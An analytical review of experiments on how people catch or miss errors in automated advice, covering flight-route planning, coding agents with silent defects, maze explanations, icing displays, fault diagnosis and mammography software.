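Pilot S6 was the only sketching-only pilot to choose the eastern route. He reached it without a suggestion by planning one leg at a time, the method that had helped others in Case 1.

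After assessing the weather, he zoomed in on the area around Denver and asked where to go after Pueblo. He picked Amarillo over Tucumcari, which is further west, because Amarillo was further from a storm west of Tucumcari. From Amarillo he considered Wichita Falls, Abilene and Tucumcari, and picked Wichita Falls, which led him between the two severe storms. Layton and colleagues also describe this as elimination by aspects, where the test was each choice of the next waypoint. He never compared the eastern route as a whole with a western one.

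S6 was also using the wrong map. The forecast display showed moderate storms just south of Pueblo, which probably helped turn him east, but the current display showed none there. Layton and colleagues say he should have used current weather for a decision so early in the flight. They found other pilots making the same mistake, apparently without realising which display they had open. For S6 at least, part of the problem was confusion about the displays, which is unrelated to trust in a computer's advice.

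S6's case limits what one can conclude from Case 1. Near Dupree, the danger was on the leg the pilot was about to choose, so a close-up view showed it. On the Cheyenne flight, it was several legs ahead, and a series of sensible local choices led towards it. Planning leg by leg draws attention to the area near the next leg, which helps only when the important evidence is there. This does not fully explain what S6 did, because he eventually had to draw the legs around Wichita Falls too. By then he was looking at a route between two severe storms, but he did not turn back.

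Layton and colleagues use S6 to argue against the simple rule that designers should keep the person "in the loop" by leaving more of the work to them. S6 did all the route-finding himself and still chose the poor route. His case is enough to show that planning the route oneself does not guarantee a good choice, but one case cannot show whether it reduces the number of poor choices on average.

S6 may also have been unusually hasty. On the Oakland flight he sketched one southern route, checked it for turbulence, and selected it without opening the wind display or trying anything else. If he tended to stop at the first acceptable plan, his choice in Case 3 may reflect his habits more than the sketching tool's influence.

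### What the pilots preferred afterwards

At the debriefing, both A9 and S6 said they preferred the western route. S6 had not compared the two routes while planning, so he plausibly recognised the eastern route as worse once somebody asked him to compare them. A9's change of mind is more puzzling, because he had already drawn a western route and looked at it. But the debriefing gave him a different task. During the flight he was looking for a plan he could accept, and a single objection was enough to rule out a route. At the debriefing he had to judge all the routes, including the one he had been treating as the fallback.

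Other explanations are possible. When a researcher asks a pilot to assess routes he did not choose, he may suspect that he chose badly. The pilots also had more time to think, and after four flights they knew the program better. Layton and colleagues don't report how often pilots who had chosen the western route changed their minds in the same interview. If many of them did, A9 and S6 may have changed theirs for reasons unrelated to the flaw.

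A pilot could also prefer the western route without finding the flaw in the eastern one, perhaps because going west left him more places to divert to. Smith and McCoy quote a pilot who gave much the same reason for passing west of a storm, though they don't say which flight he was discussing. So the debriefing is good evidence that A9 and S6 could rank the two routes correctly when asked to compare them, but weaker evidence that they saw why the program had gone wrong. Neither man's answer shows that he would make the comparison on another flight, with no interviewer to prompt him.

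### Whether "overreliance" explains anything

Layton and colleagues object to calling these pilots "overreliant" or "overtrusting". They consider the words "rather shallow labels" because a designer can learn from them that pilots accepted too much, but not what to change. For Case 1, they instead trace the steps that led sketching-only pilots to doubt the forecast at Dupree. Smith and colleagues add that an automatic suggestion affects two stages of planning, generating options and evaluating them.

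The objection is fair if "overreliance" means blind trust. In Case 1, none of the ten automatic-group pilots worked out a plan south of the storm, but in Case 3, nine of the same ten explored more than one kind of route. They used the same program in both cases, less than two hours apart. A fixed level of trust cannot explain both results, so the explanation must involve something about the flights themselves.

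A milder kind of trust is harder to rule out. A pilot who half-trusts the computer might explore alternatives carefully and still scrutinize its suggestion less than his own ideas. This reasonably describes A9, who discarded his own route because of one fault and never seriously questioned the computer's. Another pilot said in praise of the program, "It's like delegating responsibility." Layton and colleagues quote him to show that pilots liked the design, but the remark could equally be a sign of the trust they are reluctant to use as an explanation. To separate trust from acceptance by default, an experimenter could show pilots the same eastern route as a complete plan on the screen, telling some that the computer recommended it and others that it was merely one possibility. If both groups accepted it equally often, the computer's authority would not be needed to explain the result.

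The researchers' own explanation also has a weakness, because they drew it from the same results it explains. They did not predict the Case 1 difference, so they must have worked out the sequence at Dupree after seeing the results. They did predict that some automatic-group pilots would choose the eastern route in Case 3, but they write that they had to develop deeper explanations for why pilots who had explored alternatives accepted it. Their explanation may well be correct, but it needs to be tested on new data.

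Much of the argument depends on what the pilots did not say. Layton and colleagues are careful about this when they discuss C4, writing that there is "no evidence" that he considered the uncertainty of the storm. In their conclusions, they make the stronger claim that pilots who saw the computer's suggestion in Cases 1 and 3 "clearly reasoned less (or not at all)" about it. The pilots' silence alone can't support this claim. An experienced pilot may glance at the distance between a route and a storm, judge it sufficient and say nothing because the judgement takes no effort.

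Pilots who sketched also had more occasions to speak. Suppose a pilot has an independent 10% chance of voicing a doubt about the forecast at each decision. If he draws eight legs, deciding on each one separately, the chance that he voices at least one doubt is 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%. If he makes one decision about a finished route, the chance is 10%. The transcripts would then show a large difference between the groups even though every pilot was equally inclined to doubt the forecast at each decision.

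In Case 1, six of the ten sketching-only pilots flew further from the storm than the computer's route, and a greater opportunity to talk would not explain that choice. Their choices were consistent with their remarks, which makes Dupree's account fairly convincing for that flight. Case 3 lacks this support because the difference in final choices between the groups is too small to rule out chance.

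A pilot can also question the forecast after seeing the program's suggestion. On the New Orleans flight, C8 asked the program for a route twice, with different limits, and both times it suggested going north. He reasoned aloud about the forecast, the aircraft's position and the drawbacks of avoiding all the uncertainty, then chose to go south.

Most of this evidence comes from four or five pilots. S6 was the only pilot in the sketching-only group to choose the poor route in Case 3, and A9 represents three other automatic-group pilots whose sessions are only summarized. The researchers report that "several" pilots eliminated the western route because of turbulence but give no exact number, and they report no check on whether two people coding the same tape would have agreed. The protocols make it credible that a pilot can search for alternatives and still return to a poor suggestion, but there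 are too few to establish how often that happens or whether a more visible flaw would have stopped A9.

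## Experiments comparing errors that are easy and hard to see

To find out whether a more obvious error would have stopped pilots such as A9, researchers have to vary the error. Few have done so, and they mostly tested programmers or members of the public rather than pilots. Some changed the difficulty of the task, while others changed the size of the error, added a warning, or displayed the same error more clearly.

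### How an aid's easy mistakes affect trust

In 2006, Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson reported two experiments in which people looked for targets with the help of an automated aid. In the first, the aid missed targets either on easy trials, where people could readily do the task themselves, or on difficult ones. The second compared an aid that erred only on difficult trials with one that also erred on easy trials, and varied whether the errors were misses or false alarms.

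In both experiments, people whose aid made easy errors trusted it less and disagreed with it more often on the difficult trials. They also became willing to report a target on weaker evidence and performed worse overall. Misses and false alarms had similar effects.

In the first experiment this distrust was misplaced, because the aid missed targets only on easy trials and people were overruling it on difficult ones, where it was most reliable. They may have assumed that a machine that fails at a simple task must also fail at a hard one. That is usually a fair assumption about a colleague, but software can fail at tasks people find easy and still do well at harder ones. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson suggested telling operators specifically what the aid does badly.

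If a planning aid makes errors only where its user can't easily detect them, the user has no reason to trust it less and may even count the errors as successes.

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) measured how much people's trust in an automated aid changes after each success or failure. Seventy-five people studied a set of pictures and then, in forty trials, tried to pick the one they had seen from a pair. In each trial they chose a picture, saw the aid's recommendation, chose again, learned whether their final answer was right, and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. On average, a correct recommendation raised trust by 1.2 to 1.9 points, depending on how the person had answered, and a wrong one lowered it by 3.7 to 5.0 points.

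The feedback let participants recognise every error, so the experiment did not test unnoticed errors, but its averages allow a rough estimate of their effect. Among people who answered correctly both before and after the recommendation, trust rose by 1.2 points when the aid was right and fell by 3.7 when it was wrong. If the aid is wrong 30% of the time, their trust should fall by about 0.3 points per trial (0.7 × 1.2 − 0.3 × 3.7). If they notice only half of the errors and take the rest for correct answers, their trust should instead rise by about 0.5 points per trial (0.85 × 1.2 − 0.15 × 3.7), although the aid is no more accurate. This estimate can hold only for a while, since trust cannot rise indefinitely.

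Trust in the aid also fell less after an error when the person got the right answer anyway (3.7 points compared with 5.0). Yang and colleagues find this worrying because the outcome of a task depends on more than the aid. In flight planning, luck could hide an error completely. If a pilot flies between two storms and the gap stays open, he has no sign that the advice was bad.

A newer experiment did not find that errors on easy tasks discouraged people more than errors on hard ones. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 American adults an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams. The tool made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, and would receive 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bid fell from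 27 cents after one error to 21 cents after five. People who had seen errors on simple diagrams bid 23 cents on average and those who had seen errors on complex diagrams bid 25, a difference that could well be due to chance (p = 0.161).

The two sets of results may be compatible. People searching for targets are more likely to notice an aid's mistake when the target is easy to see, so the easy errors in the 2006 experiments were probably also more visible. Anthis and colleagues made every error plain and displayed the tool's error rate afterwards. If visibility causes most of the loss of trust, the difference between the effects of easy and hard errors should shrink under those conditions, as it did. But the tasks may also explain the different results, since bidding for a diagram tool is very different from overruling a detection aid. Easy errors also lowered people's expectations of AI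 slightly more than hard ones did, even though the bids hardly changed. An experiment would have to vary task difficulty and error visibility separately to settle the matter.

### Silent defects in code

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) compared hidden and visible errors in the work of a coding agent, an AI program that writes and edits code on request. The 36 participants were aged 19 to 35 and could all program in Python. Six rated themselves beginners, 23 intermediate and seven advanced.

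Each participant completed six short tasks in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote correct code for one task, code with a silent defect for another, and code that failed visibly for the third. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, or question the agent. The code had to pass automatic checks before they could submit it, and the instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality.

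Code with a silent defect passed the checks. In one task, the agent had to total the charges for each member of a club, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A programmer could expose the defect by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should total zero. In the visible version of the task, the code returned an empty result, failed the checks, and came with a comment describing the problem.

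Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they left it in place (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was almost as high when they had missed a defect as when they had fixed one, so a supervisor could not have used it to decide which code to check again.

More proficient programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 16.7%, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1% (p = 0.041). The advanced group had only seven people, so its figure is imprecise, but they still failed to fix more than four defects in ten. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

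Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must be a result of finding the defect, because a person who finds one then has to repair it and test the repair. The difference therefore doesn't show that participants who missed the defect should have taken more time. The differences between tasks are also evidence against a simple link between time and success. Participants averaged 8.7 minutes on a timetable task and only one of twelve fixed its defect, whereas nine of twelve fixed the refund defect in an average of 6.1 minutes.

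All six silent defects met the earlier definition of a subtle error, but the share of people who fixed each one ranged from 8% to 75%. In the timetable task, the code merged two classes if one started exactly when the other ended. Programmers had to think of this boundary case themselves to notice the defect, whereas the billing instructions already mentioned refunds. An average for "subtle errors" therefore depends heavily on which errors the researchers chose.

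Dissanayake and colleagues also traced how far each attempt to check the code got:

| Stage reached | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the automatic checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, bringing the total to 28. By far the largest drop is between doing some checking and examining a relevant risk. Many people reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work, neither of which was likely to reveal the defect. One participant recalled that when the tests and automatic checks passed, "I assumed the solution was correct." Pilot A9's turbulence check on the Cheyenne flight was just as unlikely to reveal the real danger.

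In the refund example, programmers can run the code on an invented case and see the result at once. A pilot cannot try out a route before flying it, so a comparable flaw in a flight plan should, if anything, be harder to confirm.

The experiment gives no catch rate for visible failures to compare with the 39%. Participants had to get the code past the checks to finish the task, so they could not accept a visibly broken version. The failed checks and the comment also alerted participants to the defect, so the study tests warnings as well as visibility. To separate the two, the researchers could have left out the failed checks for some participants to see how many noticed the empty result unprompted, and made the checks flag the refund defect for others.

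### Alertness after a visible failure

A visible error might still do some good by making people more careful with the next proposal. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came straight after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 (9.1%) when they had completed one task with correct code in between. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.046) and remained so after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty (p = 0.020). Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a failure makes people alert briefly and that a single success may be enough to undo this.

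The 9.1% comes from only six people, and fading alertness doesn't fully explain it. If alertness just wore off, people should return to their usual rate of finding defects. The best available estimate of that rate is the 39% fixed by participants who met the silent defect before the visible failure in the same round. The six people did far worse, perhaps because they were weaker programmers or unlucky, or because the correct task made them less careful than they had been at the start. The 50% is not clearly higher than 39% either, given the size of the groups.

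Even the 39% is not a clean baseline, because participants met the three kinds of code in the same order in both rounds. By the second round, all of them had already seen a visible failure. Some ended the first round with the visible failure and began the second with a silent defect, with only their results in between.

The published counts also differ by one defect. The two groups add up to 13 defects fixed out of 35, but the paper gives an overall rate of 40% for silent defects that followed a visible failure, which would be 14 out of 35. If the missing case belongs to the six people, their rate doubles to 18%. The researchers call the result suggestive rather than conclusive.

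Detailed feedback may have a more lasting effect than a visible failure. After the first round, the researchers showed participants how their three solutions had performed. Participants then fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. They had become better at choosing what to test and at understanding the results, but they checked no more often than before, as about 92% of attempts in both rounds included some additional checking. Practice could account for part of this improvement, because there was no comparison group without feedback.

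### Making the same error easier to see

The programmers' visible and silent defects were different mistakes, so a stronger test would keep the task and the mistake the same and change only how easy the mistake is to see. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) came close to this with mazes in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*.

Their online participants had to decide which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In the hardest mazes, which were 50 squares by 50, one group saw only the suggested exit. A second group also saw a highlighted path to it. When the suggestion was wrong, this path went through a wall, so a person who followed it carefully could find the mistake. For a third group, the path turned blue after it crossed the wall.

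People who saw the highlighted path accepted fewer wrong exits than those who saw only the suggestion. The 15 people who saw the blue line accepted none. All these groups faced equally difficult mazes and suggestions that were wrong equally often, so this is good evidence that people are more likely to reject an error when it is easier to see.

The finding of zero acceptances is less certain. If each of the 15 people saw three wrong suggestions, as the design implies, they had 45 chances to accept one. Even if the true acceptance rate were about 6%, 45 independent chances would produce no acceptances one time in twenty. The researchers also added this group later, as an exploratory test without a hypothesis fixed in advance. The blue line is also close to a warning, and a real planning aid that could detect that its route went through a wall would not propose the route.

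In *EduPanel* (2026), experts judged an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts disagreed with 29% of ratings that were wrong by two points, 41% of those wrong by three and 55% of those wrong by four. They also disagreed with 10% of the correct ratings, so some of their disagreement with the wrong ones may have come from a general tendency to object.

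Experts caught larger errors more often, but they still let through 45% of the largest. Larger errors are also more serious, which gives people another reason to object, so visibility alone may not explain the trend. The experts often recognised that the AI's rating was wrong but rarely changed their own. A count of final decisions can therefore miss errors that people noticed but did not act on.

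### When explanations help people find an error

If people miss errors that take effort to find, an explanation of the AI's answer should help by reducing that effort. In one experiment with 340 participants, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that a highlighted path reduced overreliance in the largest mazes but made no clear difference in small or medium-sized ones. Checking the path took about as long as solving a small maze, but was far less work than solving a large one.

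The form of the explanation also mattered. Some people received the path as written directions ("left, left, up") and had to trace it through the maze themselves. They accepted more wrong suggestions than people who saw the path highlighted, and about as many as people who received no explanation.

Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) found what looks like the opposite pattern in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*. They asked 200 people with university degrees to read short biographies and decide whether each person was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. An AI suggested a profession, and for about half the participants it also highlighted the words that had most influenced its suggestion. These highlights made participants less likely to agree with wrong suggestions when the decision was easy, but the benefit disappeared as decisions became harder.

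The researchers measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they had no AI. If a is the share of people who chose the most popular answer, the difficulty score is

1 − (a − 0.2) / 0.8.

The score is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the answers are spread evenly over the five professions. The biographies with wrong suggestions had scores from 0.1, where 92% of people had chosen the most popular answer, to 0.66, where 47% had. As the score rose, people accepted many more wrong suggestions, whether or not they saw explanations. For the hardest biographies, people who saw explanations accepted slightly more wrong suggestions than people who didn't.

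Participants also classified some biographies before they had AI support, which provides a baseline like the sketching-only group of pilots. At every level of difficulty, people chose the AI's wrong answer more often after seeing it suggested, even for easy biographies, where most would otherwise have chosen a different answer. Zhang and colleagues had expected the AI to have little effect on easy decisions, but the result shows that people do not automatically reject a suggestion that conflicts with an obvious answer.

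The evidence on explanations is weaker than the title suggests. The relationship between explanations and difficulty was statistically significant for agreement with the AI (p = 0.039), but not for whether people chose the correct profession (p = 0.118). The researchers also compared the two groups with the baseline without AI and found no significant difference at any level of difficulty. Explanations may well help more with easy decisions, but this experiment alone does not establish that.

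The two studies can both be right because their tasks were difficult in different ways. A large maze takes a long time to solve, but it has one definite answer, and anyone can see whether a line crosses a wall. An ambiguous biography takes no longer to read than a clear one, but it is harder to choose between the plausible answers. Highlighting the word "patients" shows why the AI suggested a physician, but it doesn't help a reader decide whether the person is actually a surgeon. Fok and Weld (2023) proposed that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer, which fits both results. They also argue that most tasks do not allow easy verification.

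Whether an explanation would help a pilot depends on the flaw. If a proposed route crosses a storm on the current radar, drawing the route over the radar picture works like the highlighted path in the maze. On the Cheyenne flight, the computer could have accurately reported that it selected the eastern route because the forecast showed no rain or turbulence along it. That explanation would have been more like the highlighted words, because it would have given the reason for the choice without helping the pilot judge whether the forecast was reliable.

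More recent experiments find that explanations can help, but don't establish when. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar with AI suggestions. Partial explanations reduced overreliance, and full explanations reduced it further. This fits Fok and Weld's account, since spelling and grammar have rules that a reader can often check. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that written explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%, with a margin of error from no effect to 33%. This average could combine a clear benefit for some errors with none for others.

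Researchers seldom directly compare errors that are easy and hard to see. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how studies measure reliance on AI, notes that these studies often leave out task difficulty, although it can change people's behaviour considerably. People who lack expertise tend to depend more on AI as a task becomes more complex. Experts might avoid this on familiar problems but still depend more on AI when a flaw is outside their usual experience.

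### When a check is worth making

Vasconcelos and colleagues explain overreliance as a choice in which people weigh the effort of checking against what they would gain from it. They disagree with accounts that treat overreliance as an unavoidable result of human psychology. The earlier rule for when to check, p × L > c, is a simple version of this idea, but it assumes that a check always finds the flaw. To correct this, let d be the chance that a check reveals a flaw that is present. As before, p is the chance of a flaw, L the loss it would cause and c the effort of checking.

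Without a check, the expected loss is p × L. With one, the person pays c and still suffers the loss whenever the check misses the flaw, so the expected cost is c + p × (1 − d) × L. The check is therefore worthwhile when

p × d × L > c.

A subtle error lowers d and raises c, and both changes make checking less worthwhile. Suppose a flawed plan wastes an hour. If 2% of plans contain a subtle flaw and a check finds it 40% of the time, the check saves an average of 0.02 × 0.4 × 60 minutes, or about half a minute, so it is worth making only if it takes less time than that. If 8% of plans contain an obvious flaw that a glance finds 95% of the time, the glance takes a few seconds and saves an average of more than four and a half minutes.

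The maze experiments support parts of this account. Checking a highlighted path took less effort than following written directions, and people who saw the highlighted path accepted fewer wrong suggestions. In another experiment, with 114 people, Vasconcelos and colleagues paid either 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct maze. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the reward was higher, which suggests that overreliance is not purely a habit, since a habit should not depend on the size of the reward.

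The stakes in aviation are far higher than 50 cents, so the rule rarely justifies skipping a check on a storm. It explains less about the Cheyenne flight, because the pilots there did make checks, but some chose checks that were unlikely to reveal the flaw.

The programmers had the same difficulty, and it may also explain why they were so confident. When a check finds nothing, the chance that the proposal is flawed falls from p to

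p × (1 − d) / (1 − p × d),

assuming that the check never raises a false alarm. Suppose that p is 10% and a programmer believes that the check would find 90% of defects. Once the code passes, the programmer should put the chance of a defect at about 1%. If the check would really find only 10% of defects, the chance is still about 9%. The programmer has paid for the check and learned almost nothing, but feels much safer. In this situation, advice to "check more carefully" could make the problem worse unless the person also knows what to check.

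The rule also leaves out the harm of rejecting good proposals. The experts in *EduPanel* disagreed with 10% of correct ratings. If 5 ratings in every 100 were wrong by four points, the experts would catch about 3 of them and also object to 9 or 10 of the 95 correct ones. They might decide that catching 3 errors was not worth so much unnecessary disagreement. In planning, an operator who rejects a sound route may lose time and fuel, or replace it with a worse one.

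### Why removing obvious errors may not help much

Developers usually try to reduce the total number of errors an aid makes, and obvious errors are often the easiest to find and fix. If the subtle errors remain, the benefit can be smaller than one would expect from the improved accuracy. The following example compares two aids using invented numbers. Both make two subtle errors in every 100 plans, but Aid B makes far fewer obvious ones. The last column assumes that people come to trust Aid B and check it less effectively.

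| | Aid A | Aid B | Aid B with more trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors per 100 plans | 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Subtle errors per 100 plans | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Obvious errors that people catch | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Subtle errors that people catch | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Plans that are flawed and adopted | 1.6% | 1.225% | 1.625% |

Out of every 100 plans from Aid A, people adopt 8 × 0.05 = 0.4 with obvious errors and 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 with subtle errors. Aid B makes only a quarter as many errors, but the number of flawed plans people adopt falls by less than a quarter, because they already caught most of the errors that Aid B no longer makes. If people using Aid B catch only 20% of subtle errors, they adopt slightly more flawed plans than with Aid A.

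Trust would have to reduce detection by almost half for this to happen. The two aids are equally harmful when people catch about 21% of Aid B's subtle errors. Above that level, Aid B is safer, provided that its subtle errors are no more serious than Aid A's. It also gives people fewer bad plans to reject.

People using Aid B would plausibly become less careful because they would see so few mistakes. They would notice an error in about one plan in 78, or about one in 114 after their checking had worsened, compared with about one in 12 with Aid A. One of twelve regular AI users whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed described this change by saying, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

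None of these experiments measured how much detection falls as visible errors become rarer. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson showed that visible errors make people disagree with an aid more, but that includes disagreeing when it is right. Yang and colleagues measured trust, not detection, and told participants about every error. An experimenter could fill in the last column with real numbers by giving two groups of experts the same subtle errors and the same sound plans, and adding frequent obvious errors for only one group. The aid with few obvious errors would be more dangerous if its group caught less than about half as many subtle errors as the other group.

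## Wrong advice in icing, process control and medical imaging

Most of the people in those comparisons were programmers or members of the public. Researchers have also given wrong advice to pilots, trained operators and radiologists, and several of their experiments included people who did the same task without an aid. These experiments can help show how many more people go wrong when an aid misleads them than when they work without one, a question the Cheyenne flight was too small to settle.

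### Ice on the wings or on the tail

Ice can make an aircraft's wings stall, or suddenly lose lift. It can also stall the tailplane, the small horizontal wing at the back. The two stalls need nearly opposite responses. A pilot recovers from a wing stall by lowering the nose and adding power, and from a tailplane stall by pulling back on the controls and retracting the flaps. A pilot who mistakes one for the other can make the stall worse.

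Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, tested two aids for this problem with 27 pilots. Nine pilots had a status display showing where the ice was, nine had a command display telling them what to do, and nine had no aid. Each pilot flew 20 approaches in a simulator that reproduced the shaking of an iced aircraft. Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), in *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety*, add that eight approaches involved wing ice, eight tailplane ice and four no ice, and that the aids' information was right 70% of the time.

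Pilots with accurate information from either display handled the ice better than pilots with no aid, and pilots with inaccurate information handled it worse. Bragg and colleagues report stalls in 30% of cases without an aid, 18% with accurate information and 89% with inaccurate information, without separating the two displays. Wrong advice raised the stall rate by 59 percentage points compared with no aid. The stall rate doesn't measure how many pilots followed the advice, because some may have rejected it but lost time working out what to do instead.

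These figures also suggest that the aids did more harm than good overall. If the rates apply to all the approaches, a pilot with an aid that is right 70% of the time would stall in 0.7 × 18 + 0.3 × 89, or about 39% of cases, compared with 30% for a pilot with no aid. More generally, let q be the share of advice that is wrong, G the improvement in performance when the advice is right, and D the deterioration when it is wrong. An aid helps on average only if (1 − q) × G is greater than q × D, which means that

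q < G / (G + D).

Here G is 12 points and D is 59, so the aid would have to be wrong less than about 17% of the time. The true limit could be lower, because pilots might follow a more accurate aid more readily and so lose more when it was wrong.

Wrong information was especially harmful on the command display. Sarter and Schroeder therefore suggested that status displays may be better for high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. A year later, Bragg and colleagues, who included Sarter, thought a command display might be preferable when a pilot has to react immediately, as in a stall, even though some commands would be wrong. They favoured the status display when there is more time, or when a wrong action would be very dangerous. By that rule, a pilot choosing a route around a distant storm should see the weather before seeing a recommended route.

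The researchers did not rate how hard the wrong information was to detect. The shaking of the simulator contradicted it, but pilots may not have been used to relying on that evidence. In a survey from the same project, 93% of the 386 regional airline pilots who replied said they detected ice mainly by looking for it, and pilots cannot always see the tailplane. Wrong information was also especially harmful when the icing condition was unfamiliar. This fits the idea that hidden errors do more damage, but pilots in an unfamiliar situation may also have fewer ideas of their own to fall back on.

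### A misdiagnosed fault

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) used a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When an alarm went off, the operator had to identify the fault, such as a leaking valve or a broken sensor, and order the right repair. An aid proposed a diagnosis, which the operator could check by opening system readings.

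In the first experiment, the researchers trained 56 engineering students, all of whom passed a test on the possible faults. Fourteen worked without the aid, and the other 42 each used one of three versions of it. One version gave only a diagnosis, another also listed the necessary actions, and the third carried out those actions once the student confirmed the diagnosis. The researchers warned the students that the aid was not perfect and told them to check its diagnoses. The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly before it got one wrong.

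Eighteen of the 42 students (43%) followed the wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 without an aid identified the fault correctly (two-sided Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.02). The difference of 36 percentage points is similar to the 30 points on the Cheyenne flight and much less likely to be due to chance, but each result depends on a single piece of bad advice.

The three versions of the aid misled similar numbers of students (six, seven and five of 14). All three stated the same wrong diagnosis, whereas the icing displays presented different kinds of information, so this finding does not necessarily contradict the icing result.

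This aid did more good than harm. When it was right, the students who used it diagnosed almost every fault correctly, while the unaided group got about 91% right. That makes G about 9 points and D about 36, so the aid would help as long as it was wrong less than 20% of the time. It was wrong on one fault in 19, or about 5%.

The same students faced checks of different lengths, so the experiment also provides some of the evidence that Lyell and Coiera's review could not about how the effort of checking affects whether people do it. When the aid was right, students completed 97.6% of the necessary steps if the check required two readings and 93.1% if it required three or four. They completed 91.1% for the most complex faults, which also required them to intervene in the system and see how it responded. Students with the most automated version were especially likely to leave out these interventions.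 More demanding checks made people skip more steps, but the effect was too small to explain why 43% followed the wrong diagnosis.

### Opening the data and missing the contradiction

Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, seven had not opened all the readings they needed. The other 11 had opened them all, and Manzey and colleagues state that these readings unequivocally contradicted the aid. The students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, while those who followed the aid spent no longer than usual.

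Manzey and colleagues suspected that these students had looked at the readings without taking them in. The timing alone is weak evidence for this, because a person who notices a contradiction naturally slows down. In a second experiment with 88 students, the researchers therefore stopped the simulation as soon as each student accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, and asked what the readings had shown.

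Eleven students followed the aid this time. Six had not made all the necessary checks. One of the other five remembered the contradictory readings correctly but could not clearly explain why he had ignored them. The remaining four could not correctly report what they had looked at, and three of them said that the nitrogen flow was at its standard level when it was actually much lower. Only four of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis had similar gaps in their memory.

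Inattention is a good explanation for these four cases, but faulty memory is also possible. The wrong diagnosis implied a standard nitrogen flow, so the three students may have seen the low reading and misremembered it after accepting the diagnosis. Asking some students about the readings before they decided would help distinguish these explanations.

Across the two experiments, 16 of the 29 people who followed the aid had opened everything they needed to prove it wrong. A record of which displays an operator opened is therefore poor evidence that they checked a proposal properly. For example, all thirty pilots on the Cheyenne flight opened the radar. Pilot A9's mistake differed from the students' because he took in what he read but had checked the wrong thing.

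The second experiment also compared a first failure with a second. Half of the students received a wrong diagnosis for their very first fault. After five or twenty correct diagnoses, the aid then gave every student a wrong diagnosis at the end:

| Correct diagnoses just before the final error | Followed it, no earlier failure | Followed it, one earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
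| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

In total, 9 of 44 students followed the aid's wrong diagnosis when it was the aid's first failure, and 2 of 44 did so when it was the second. Manzey and colleagues report p < 0.03 for this difference, while Fisher's exact test gives about 0.049. The students' checking supports the result. Among those who worked through twenty correct diagnoses, the students who had seen an early failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, and the others opened 92.0%. This difference lasted for the whole session, even though trust in the aid gradually recovered. In the coding experiment, by contrast, any alertness after a visible failure seemed to disappear after one correct task.

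The researchers expected a longer run of correct diagnoses to make people more likely to follow a wrong one, but the results showed no such effect. This slightly weakens the suggestion that good advice on the first two flights made pilots more willing to accept the poor route on the third, though a two-hour session cannot show what happens after months of good advice.

The share of people who follow a wrong diagnosis also varies greatly between experiments. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey) gives a range of 20% to 75% for earlier studies that used the same kind of task. Any one study's result is therefore a poor guide to how often operators in a real control room would make this mistake.

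### Cancers that the software did not mark

In breast screening, the person reading the X-rays decides whether to recall a woman for more tests. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) studied a program that marked suspicious areas on these X-rays. The program placed about two marks per case on average, many of them on harmless features. Current tools make different errors, so the results are useful mainly as evidence of how professionals respond when software misses something.

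Twenty professional readers examined 60 cases with the program's marks, and 19 others examined the same cases without them. Thirty of the cases were cancers. The researchers deliberately chose many cancers that the program had missed, so it marked only 10 correctly. It marked the wrong place in 11 and marked nothing in the other 9.

| Cancers | Recalled with the program | Recalled without it | Difference |
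|---|---|---|---|
| Marked correctly | 81% | 90% | 9 points |
| Marked in the wrong place | 53% | 66% | 13 points |
| Not marked | 21% | 46% | 25 points |

Overall, readers with the program recalled 52% of the cancers, and readers without it recalled 68%. The program's errors may not fully explain this gap, because readers with the program also recalled fewer of the cancers it marked correctly, although that difference could be due to chance. They recalled slightly fewer healthy women too, so they may have been more reluctant to recall anyone. The researchers did not assign readers to the two groups at random.

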